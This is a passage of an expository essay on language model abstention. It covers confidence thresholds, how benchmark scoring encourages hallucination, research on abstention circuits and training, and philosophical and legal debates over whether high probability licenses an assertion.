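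3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff q. In general, with n questions and an error limit α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep each answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Like the probe, the system answers only if exactly one answer remains. It is guaranteed to keep the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new questions come from the same mix as the 99 questions. If developers set a chatbot's cutoff using sports questions, the guarantee doesn't cover a citizen's question about bribery.

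The 90% guarantee also covers all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. Suppose the system withholds an answer to 800 of 1,000 questions because it keeps both "yes" and "no" as possible answers. The right answer to each of those 800 is necessarily among those kept. If the system answers the other 200 and gets 100 wrong, it has kept the right answer for 900 of the 1,000, which meets the guarantee, but half the answers it gave are false. The guarantee is also an average over topics and people, so the system may do much worse on accusations than on other questions.

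Related methods limit errors more directly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) lets a model answer only if two scores pass their thresholds, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is correct. It chooses the thresholds on one set of questions and tests them on a second set, so that both error limits hold with 90% confidence. This takes a lot of data. With one small model, one wrongly accepted question out of 28 was enough to fail the test. That is an error rate under 4%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly have been 16%, above the 15% limit.

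### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, mostly measure accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Under Chow's rule, this makes the error penalty and the threshold both 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that this is a major reason why language models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives partial credit.

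Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models. On the SimpleQA benchmark, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. With an error penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would score about −0.05 and o4-mini about −0.56.

They also trace hallucinations to pretraining, when a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday can't work it out. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how many are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, her next sighting has roughly a one in five chance of being a new species.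 Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The theorem behind this says that, with a probability of at least 99%, the hallucination rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples, s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the minimum is about 0.19. The result assumes that the facts are random and independent, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when the text does contain errors.

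This minimum applies only to pretraining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would imitate the training text poorly, so δ would be large. Later training can therefore teach a model to abstain, though doing so somewhat worsens this kind of calibration. Rare facts don't fully explain hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in several places. They suggest that the models may store such information poorly.

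Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored instead of adding special tests for hallucination, which developers could ignore. Penalizing errors is an old idea, used in some school exams, but they add that the penalty should be stated in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. In one version, the model is told that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to an error penalty of 3. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt and do well under all penalties, whereas with hidden penalties, models that abstain often and models that rarely abstain would each do well under different ones.

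### The SimpleQA experiment

*Measuring short-form factuality* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA was meant to reward models for not answering when they aren't confident, but developers often report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to test whether different scoring rules would favour a simple method of reducing hallucinations. They tested four models in February 2026, and newer models have since replaced all four.

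The method was a consistency check in which a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. When instructed never to abstain, the model instead picked the better of the two answers. In the table below, the arrows go from the score without the check to the score with it. The last two columns show scores without the check, which Moon quotes from the same experiment.

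| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Stated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 3 | Stated penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also prevented many errors. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from about 28% to 9%, while its share of right answers fell by 10 percentage points. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0.

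The negative scores are more worrying. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below the 0 they would have received for abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 3 Pro had the worst score despite having the highest accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score despite having the lowest accuracy. Kalai and colleagues warn that they used default settings and didn't design the experiment to compare models. But the reversal shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a model when errors are heavily penalized.

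The four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Models in other experiments responded even less. Wang and colleagues told ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models' abstention rates hardly changed. When the researchers instead applied Chow's threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, every model scored better on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores at high penalties were still below 0 because the stated confidence was too high. Moon found that raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 didn't make small open models abstain more, but instructing them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. A model that abstains often may therefore be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than the stakes. For now, it seems safer for developers to enforce a threshold outside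 the model, using confidence scores recalibrated on similar questions.

### Who should set the threshold?

People rarely tell a chatbot how bad an error would be. Kalai and colleagues accept this as a drawback of open rubrics, which test models under conditions that ordinary users don't create. They also note that the right penalty depends on the context. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but overstating how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous.

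A model may have a threshold even if nobody sets one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that the model Qwen 80B, given no instruction about a threshold, tended to abstain when its confidence was below 67.5%. By Chow's rule, that corresponds to an error penalty of about 2, which probably nobody chose. Developers' published rules don't necessarily determine a threshold either. OpenAI's, for example, rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

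Users often know the stakes best. A student revising for a quiz might accept a threshold of 0.6, while a journalist checking a story might want 0.99. But an error can harm someone other than the user. If a system wrongly tells a citizen that a minister took bribes, the citizen may lose very little, while the minister may lose his career. A threshold based only on the harm to the citizen would be too low.

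The organisation that deploys a system can sometimes estimate the costs of abstaining and of making an error. If a pathologist's review costs a hospital €50 and a wrong diagnosis costs €10,000, abstaining costs 0.005 times as much as an error, and the threshold should be 0.995. The operator of a general chatbot can't do this for every conversation, and a single threshold would be too strict for some questions and too lax for others. As a reasonable compromise, the operator could set a default for each type of question, with a particularly high one for accusations against named people. Users could raise any threshold, but lower it only where an error would harm nobody else.

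## Does a model's confidence pick out the questions it should leave open?

The confidence scores behind a threshold can fail in two ways. They can be wrong, which recalibration often repairs. Even reasonable scores may not identify the questions a model should leave open, because they estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and some questions have no right answer to find. These questions rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary detail or ask for something that nobody knows.

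*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses the example of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the total can't be calculated because the problem never gives the rate for the first 16. A model that assumes 25 cents will answer $8. If it makes that assumption in all ten attempts, its confidence in "$8", measured by agreement between samples, will be 1, and recalibrating on ordinary arithmetic problems would hardly lower it.

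An ideal confidence score could in principle cover both failures. Any exact price for the call is a guess, so the score would be low for every such price. But token probabilities and agreement between samples compare possible answers with one another, so one answer can score much higher than the others even when all of them are unfounded.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, separate three kinds of unanswerable question. Some break a formal rule, for example by dividing by zero. Some, like the bribery question, have an answer that the available evidence doesn't determine. Others assume something false.

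### Do models use their confidence when they abstain?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by a team at Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested this in four phases, using only questions with a right answer.

In Phase 1, the team turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave the models no way to abstain, because a confidence score recorded when a model can abstain may already reflect its decision to do so. They took the probability that a model put on its chosen option and recalibrated it using 1,000 other questions. Separately, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o, the main model, got 63.7% of the questions right.

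Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence from Phase 1 predicted which ones better than anything else the team measured. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The standardized effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant outside knowledge. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

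Phase 3 tested whether changing Gemma 3 27B's internal activations would change how often it abstained. The team averaged the activations over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and over 25 where the two were close. They then added the difference between the averages to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 new questions. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. At the strongest settings, subtracting the difference raised abstention to 66.5%, and adding it lowered abstention to 7.0%.

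Something in those activations clearly controls abstention, but it is less clear whether that is confidence in the answer. The team chose the 50 questions partly by the probability of the abstain option, so the difference may include a plain inclination to abstain. The same doubt applies to their estimate that shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and changes in the decision rule for 26%. Their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and a model that always picks its most likely option abstains exactly when that probability is the highest.

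In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold T, which the team raised from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Abstention rose with T, and T and confidence had about equal effects on GPT-4o (1.03 and 1.09). The team's fitted model puts GPT-4o's tipping point at roughly

T = 1.8c − 97.6

where c is its confidence from Phase 1 and both are percentages. At c = 80 this gives 46. So GPT-4o followed the instruction too cautiously, since with a confidence of 80% it abstained half the time when told to answer above 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T = c. The coefficient of c was 1.05 for DeepSeek but only 0.66 for Gemma, which barely reacted to GPT-4o's prompt at all. The team wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Even so, these models responded more than those that Wang and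 colleagues threatened with lost points, perhaps because a model has to convert a penalty into a threshold before it can apply it.

Confidence therefore seems to drive abstention, but it wasn't a very good guide to which questions GPT-4o would get wrong. In Phase 1, the model got 637 questions right. In Phase 2, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. If it would otherwise have repeated its Phase 1 answers, about 337 of those abstentions, or 60%, withheld a right answer. It got 69% of the questions it answered right, compared with an expected 64% if it had abstained at random.

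The ratings on the ten-step scale were worse than the recalibrated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet they helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the team accounted for the probabilities. A model's decision to abstain may therefore depend partly on a signal that is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models abstain on questions they shouldn't answer as asked. *TIAR* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists six types of question in AbstentionBench's 20 datasets.

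| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who will be minister in 2060? |
| False premise | When did the minister stop taking bribes? (He never took any.) |
| Underspecified context | What did the payphone call cost? |
| Underspecified intent | How old is the minister? (Two ministers fit.) |
| Stale information | Who is minister today? (The model's training ended before a reshuffle.) |
| Subjective | Is the minister a good speaker? |

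A second language model classifies each reply as abstaining or not. Its labels matched those of human graders 82.3% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

The benchmark's best-known result is that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are worse at abstaining. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reports that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average across the 20 models in the original test, even in subjects where reasoning models excel. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions tended to be worse at abstaining and produced long chains of thought on questions they should have left open. *The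 Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs, each an image and an instruction for a robot, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort went up. Across six models, abstention averaged 41.3% when the object in the instruction was missing from the image and 2.6% when several objects matched the description.

Reasoning can also help a model abstain when it should. In *TRAPSBench*, the benchmark of physics videos, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 percentage points. But on one group of questions with a false premise, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the ordinary version (71.7% compared with 82.3%). The difference probably comes from how developers train the reasoning. If training rewards only final answers to solvable problems, a model learns to produce a final answer.

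More recently, Li and Gu tested small open models on AbstentionBench's questions on mathematics, history and graduate-level science. They counted a reply as a success if it correctly answered an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 63% of the questions and Qwen3-8B on 64%, so doubling the model's size made almost no difference.

### Models that detect the problem and answer anyway

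A model that answers the payphone question may have missed that the rate isn't given, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought can show which happened. Li and Gu used an automated judge to do this for 404 unanswerable questions. Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the missing premise or other flaw in nearly four out of five of them, but in 42.7% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer.

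When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, researchers can examine only its activations. Du and Hu built pairs of mathematics and programming questions in which one question breaks a formal rule. The cotangent of −540°, for example, is undefined, but models sometimes answer 0. In 11 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, they found that a single direction in the activations ranked the two kinds of question correctly in about 94% of comparisons. They took this measurement before the model had produced a word. Pushing the activations along that direction made models more likely to point out the problem. The cosine between this direction and the one that controls refusals of harmful requests averaged only 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore do little to make it abstain on impossible questions.

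Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the decision to particular parts of a model. They looked at the scores a model gives to every possible first token of its reply, and defined

margin = (highest score of a token that begins an ordinary answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention)

A positive margin indicates the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. Across ten open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and three sets of questions, the margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

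To find which parts of a model produce the margin, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each of its components (attention heads and MLP sublayers). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also added pressure to close every gate, and the components whose gates stayed open were those that promote answering. In a separate run they added pressure to open every gate, and the components whose gates stayed closed were those that promote abstaining. Together these two groups form the "circuit", which typically contains about 5% of a model's components. The components that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the lead that answering has by then.

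Making the abstaining components up to three times as strong cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised needless abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, as a stricter threshold would. The models were already abstaining on almost a third of the answerable questions, so their main problem seems to be that they distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions poorly, rather than that they commit too readily. Nguyen and colleagues improved this with a small classifier that uses the contribution of each component of the circuit instead of only their sum. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81.4% of cases, up from 69.2%, and cut needless abstention to 12.7%. It also beat the margin by about 7 points on two sets of questions that it hadn't seen in training.

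*TRAPSBench* found a similar gap in models that watch videos. It contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. One member of a pair can be answered, and the other differs in a single respect that makes the outcome impossible to determine, such as a wall in front of a collision or a question about a ball that isn't there. The score is

accuracy × max(0, A − F)

where accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right, A is the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstains, and F is the share of answerable ones on which it abstains. A model that always abstains scores 0, and so does one that never does. Of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with 0.29. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, got 69% of the answerable questions right but abstained on only 9% of the unanswerable ones, for a score of 0.06.

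Instructing Gemini 3.1 Pro to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised its abstention on unanswerable questions from 30% to 83%. Needless abstention rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%, and accuracy stayed at 72%. If the model had been unable to tell answerable and unanswerable questions apart, the instruction would have raised both kinds of abstention by similar amounts. The researchers also trained probes on three open models, and these could usually tell answerable from unanswerable scenes, including scenes for which the model had confidently made up an outcome.

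These probes, like the one for "neither", may have picked up an accidental difference between the two kinds of question. The matched pairs in *TRAPSBench* and in Du and Hu's experiment make that less likely. Both teams also ran a stronger test by changing the activations. In *TRAPSBench*, this could make Qwen3-VL-8B abstain, but the effect depended on the prompt. Pushing the model towards abstention made it abstain on more than half of the *answerable* scenes when the prompt mentioned "I don't know", but on only 1% when it didn't.

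### Training models to abstain

If a model already detects many unanswerable questions, training may need to change only what it does next. Li and Gu tested this by training Qwen3-4B on the payphone problem and nothing else. In each of ten steps, the model answered the problem 32 times. A frozen copy of the same model, with an added instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain, scored every token of those attempts. Training then moved the model's token probabilities towards the copy's. Nobody told the model that the problem was unanswerable. The results on 744 new questions were:

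| Qwen3-4B | Right, when answerable | Abstained, when unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.6% | 47.0% | 66.9% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% | 81.9% |
| Same training on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Training on the payphone problem with the missing rate restored | 90.3% | 45.8% | 66.1% |

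The last row matters most because restoring one sentence to the problem removed the whole benefit. Training on the incomplete problem reduced the share of cases in which the model identified a flaw and answered anyway from 42.7% to 4.5%. But results depended on the choice of problem, with six other unanswerable problems giving overall results between 66.7% and 83.9%. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did better with the instruction alone. The training didn't weaken refusals, although Lim and colleagues found that suppressing abstention does. Qwen3-4B refused 98.4% of harmful requests afterwards, up from 93.8%.

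For questions that have an answer, developers more often use reinforcement learning. A method called TruthRL, for example, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked what a model learns from this. They compared it with an untrained model behind a confidence threshold, set so that both answered the same share of questions, and split the error rate into parts:

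error rate = r/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here c is coverage, r is the untrained model's error rate when it answers everything, G is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered, and D is the share of abstentions that prevented an error. Suppose an untrained model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, so r is 0.4. If it then abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it would have got wrong, D is 0.8. The remaining 70 answers include 16 errors, or 23%. If training also corrects a net 7 answers, G is 0.1 and the error rate drops to 13%.

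D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL across three models and three sets of questions. For the untrained model, it was 59.5% with plain token probabilities but 84.6% with semantic entropy. The trained models had lower error rates because they knew more answers (G averaged 5%), and were no better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest training a model only for accuracy and using a separate threshold to decide when it abstains. With a probe as the source of confidence, this gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. More practically, a developer can move the threshold later, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

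Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues reached a compatible result with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Four versions of reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, although each used only 504 questions. They also trained a separate selector to decide which answers to release, using 8,000 of the model's own answers marked right or wrong. On trivia questions, the selector had higher coverage than a recalibrated P(True) filter (30.9% versus 20.2%) and a lower error rate (14.5% versus 23.0%). On a second set of questions that the selector hadn't seen in training, it beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstains.

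### The frontier models of late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's net score ranges from −100 to 100 and uses an error penalty of 1. When the test launched, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67.

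The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so subtracting it from a model's accuracy gives the percentage of questions the model got wrong. The first two rows below come from earlier standings that Artificial Analysis published.

| Model, at its highest listed setting | Right | Net score | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% |
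| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the progress is probably greater than the table shows. Most of this progress comes from improved knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, makes half as many errors as its predecessor while leaving about the same share of questions open.

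Two of Google's Gemini 4 models nearly always hold back when they can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, and it is 4% for these two models. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is about 57%, by the figures above (12 out of 21).

The hallucination rate can be misleading, however. If Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly answered the 9% of questions that it left open, its rate would have risen from 57% to 100% without any new errors. A weak model can also get a low rate by abstaining on nearly everything, and a model with about a billion parameters led Artificial Analysis's earlier ranking with a rate of 1%. Developers' own figures are no easier to compare. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours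 later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads. With a penalty of 3, it would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 on the same answers, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% would match that score by getting only 49% of the questions right. For accusations against named people, the model that withholds more answers would probably be safer.

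## Is high probability enough to license an assertion?

Suppose a chatbot's confidence scores were perfectly calibrated and it asserted whatever passed its threshold. Nobody could object that the scores were wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about the human version of this case, and many of them think high probability alone would not be enough.

### Lotteries and long reports

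In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. After the draw, a chatbot that hasn't seen the result and asserts any claim with a probability above 0.99 will therefore assert "this ticket lost" of all 1,000 tickets. Together, these assertions imply that no ticket won, which the chatbot knows to be false. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because for any threshold t below 1, it recurs in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. At a threshold of 0.9999, 10,001 tickets are enough.

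Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961 and used it to show that three plausible principles conflict: we may accept whatever is very probable, we may not accept a contradiction, and if we may accept two claims separately, we may also accept them together. Kyburg gave up the third. Asked about any single ticket, a chatbot built on his view would say that it lost, but it would never say that all the tickets lost.

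By Chow's rule, this is a good policy. A threshold of 0.99 means that an abstention is a hundredth as bad as an error, so 1,000 abstentions would be as bad as ten errors, and the chatbot makes only one. Anyone would accept that in a quiz. The policy looks much worse if 999 of 1,000 officials took bribes and the chatbot calls all 1,000 corrupt, because it is then certain to slander one of them.

Long answers raise a related problem. If a report on a minister contains ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that the whole report is true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.95, the chatbot may assert each claim but not the whole report. For the whole report to reach 0.95, each claim would need a probability of about 0.995, or about 0.9995 if there were 100 claims. These figures change if the claims are not independent. If all ten rest on the same leaked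 ledger, they may be either all true or all false, and the probability of the whole report could be as high as 0.95. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Unlike the 1,000 claims about lottery tickets, the ten claims in the report could all be true. David Makinson pointed out in 1965 that an author can stand by every statement in her book while admitting in the preface that some of them are probably wrong, which seems reasonably modest. But some decisions depend on every claim being true. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, uses the example of drug trafficking, where the prosecution must prove that the accused possessed a drug, knew what it was and meant to traffic in it. If these three elements were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, the probability of guilt would be only 0.73.

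### Statistical evidence in court

In February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver to swerve into a parked car and didn't stop. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street. A civil court is supposed to ask whether a claim is more likely true than false, and hers probably was. She lost anyway, and the state's highest court agreed that "mathematical chances" were not enough. The philosopher Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* compares her case with invented ones about buses and looters, which are similar to the gatecrasher case that L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977.

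| Case | Evidence | Probability | Usual reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatecrasher | 1,000 people watched a rodeo and 499 paid; the organisers sue one spectator | 0.501 that he didn't pay | Not enough |
| Blue Bus | The Blue-Bus company owned 90% of the buses in the area | 0.9 that a Blue-Bus bus did the damage | Not enough |
| Blue Bus with a witness | An eyewitness says that it was a Blue-Bus bus | Perhaps less than 0.9 | Enough |
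| Looted televisions | 100 people carried televisions out of a shop and one had paid; Joe carried one | 0.99 that Joe stole his | Not enough |

The real puzzle is that, across the two versions of Blue Bus, most people would accept a verdict based on the witness but reject one based on the market share. Eyewitnesses lie and make mistakes, so trusting the witness may carry a greater risk of error. Smith thinks the same goes for ordinary speech. Someone who told Joe's family and employer that he was a thief, based only on the 99%, would wrong him much as a court would.

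Not everyone shares this reaction. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can suffice for a conviction or a finding of liability. Those who do share it have offered four main explanations.

Perhaps a verdict requires knowledge, and nobody in the Blue Bus case knows whose bus it was. Someone who takes this view can also deny that the statistics are stronger evidence than the witness's testimony. If an honest witness gives the hearer knowledge that it was a Blue-Bus bus, and whatever the hearer knows is part of her evidence, then the probability on her evidence that it was a Blue-Bus bus is 1. Smith replies that this can't explain what courts do, because formal rules settle what counts as evidence in a trial. Ho doubts that a conviction requires knowledge and suggests that the judge should ask whether one would be justified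 in *believing* the accused guilty. This still doesn't explain why 99% isn't enough to justify believing that Joe is a thief.

Evidence is sensitive to a claim when we wouldn't have it if the claim were false. David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre proposed in 2012 that bare statistics lack this sensitivity. If another company's bus had done the damage, Blue-Bus would still have owned 90% of the buses, whereas the witness would presumably have said something else. Smith objects that the witness may be secretly determined to blame Blue-Bus whatever she saw. Her testimony is then insensitive, but a court with no reason to suspect her may still rely on it. Now suppose that Joe stole on impulse and would otherwise have gone home with nothing. The evidence against him is then sensitive, because he wouldn't have been carrying a television if he hadn't stolen one, but it still isn't enough to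 convict him. A court also can't use sensitivity as a test, because it would need to know whether Joe was guilty to tell whether the evidence was sensitive.

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. The belief that a lottery ticket lost is unsafe, because a slightly different draw could have made it win. *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology* (2022) cites Pritchard and Pardo for the view that verdicts should be safe. Safety also seems to depend on facts that the court doesn't have. If Joe had been planning the theft for weeks, the belief that he was guilty could not easily have been false, but the court would be no better placed to convict him.

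Smith's own proposal, *normic support*, avoids that difficulty because it depends only on the evidence and the claim. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If the witness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. No such explanation is needed if the market share points to the wrong company, because one bus in ten belonged to somebody else. Likewise, Joe may simply be the one customer who paid, and a lottery ticket may simply be the one that won.

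Smith uses the same idea to explain an apparent exception. In 1980 a Michigan court found the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. The percentage is the same as in Blue Bus, but if a truck with a company's logo doesn't belong to that company, something needs explaining, so the logo supports the claim that Hertz owned the truck in a way that a market share doesn't.

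Requiring normic support handles the lottery by blocking the assertion, for each ticket, that it will lose. It helps less with long reports. If each of ten claims rests on a witness, the report can be false only if at least one witness went wrong, which would need explaining. The evidence therefore normically supports the whole report, even if the report's probability is 0.60 or lower. Smith accepts that a claim can have normic support and still be improbable, for instance because a witness might go wrong in so many different ways. He offers normic support as a necessary condition, which a court could combine with a probability threshold.

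The hardest case for Smith is the DNA "cold hit", in which police run a crime-scene sample through a database and it matches someone with no other known link to the crime. An innocent person could match by chance, with nothing further to explain, so Smith's standard would rule out a conviction on the match alone. Courts have convicted people on little more than that. Di Bello, in a reply to Smith, argues that if cold hits lack normic support, then so does virtually every other kind of evidence used at trial. The objection is serious because any fingerprint could in principle match by chance, and the need for an explanation is a matter of degree, which Smith's examples tend to hide.

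The contrast in Blue Bus is clear enough to be useful for chatbots, though. A 95% bribery rate among past ministers is like the market share, while a newspaper's account of payments to this minister is like the witness.

### What speakers may flatly say

Philosophers of language have approached the same problem by asking what rule governs assertion. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one should assert something only if one knows it. Part of his evidence is that people often respond to an assertion by asking "How do you know?", which presupposes that the speaker does know. It is also very odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is", although both halves could be true. And it seems wrong to tell a friend that her lottery ticket lost if you have only worked out the odds. Williamson's rule explains why, provided that the odds alone don't give you knowledge.

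Jennifer Lackey proposed a weaker rule in 2007, on which it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, even if she doesn't believe it. One of Lackey's examples is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it to her pupils because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't know that evolution occurred, since she doesn't believe it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly. Lackey's rule doesn't settle the lottery question, because whether it allows "your ticket lost" depends on whether long odds make it reasonable to believe that.

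In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) argue that both rules are too strict, because people often assert things that are uncertain or even improbable. When someone with one of 2,000 lottery tickets says she is relying on the lottery for her retirement, her friend can say "You're not going to win the lottery!" If Claire has 500 of the tickets and 1,500 colleagues have one each, a colleague who is asked who will win can say "It'll be Claire", although the probability is only one in four. A host who has received 98 acceptances can say that 98 guests are coming, although the probability that all of them come is only 37% if each has an independent 1% chance of dropping out.

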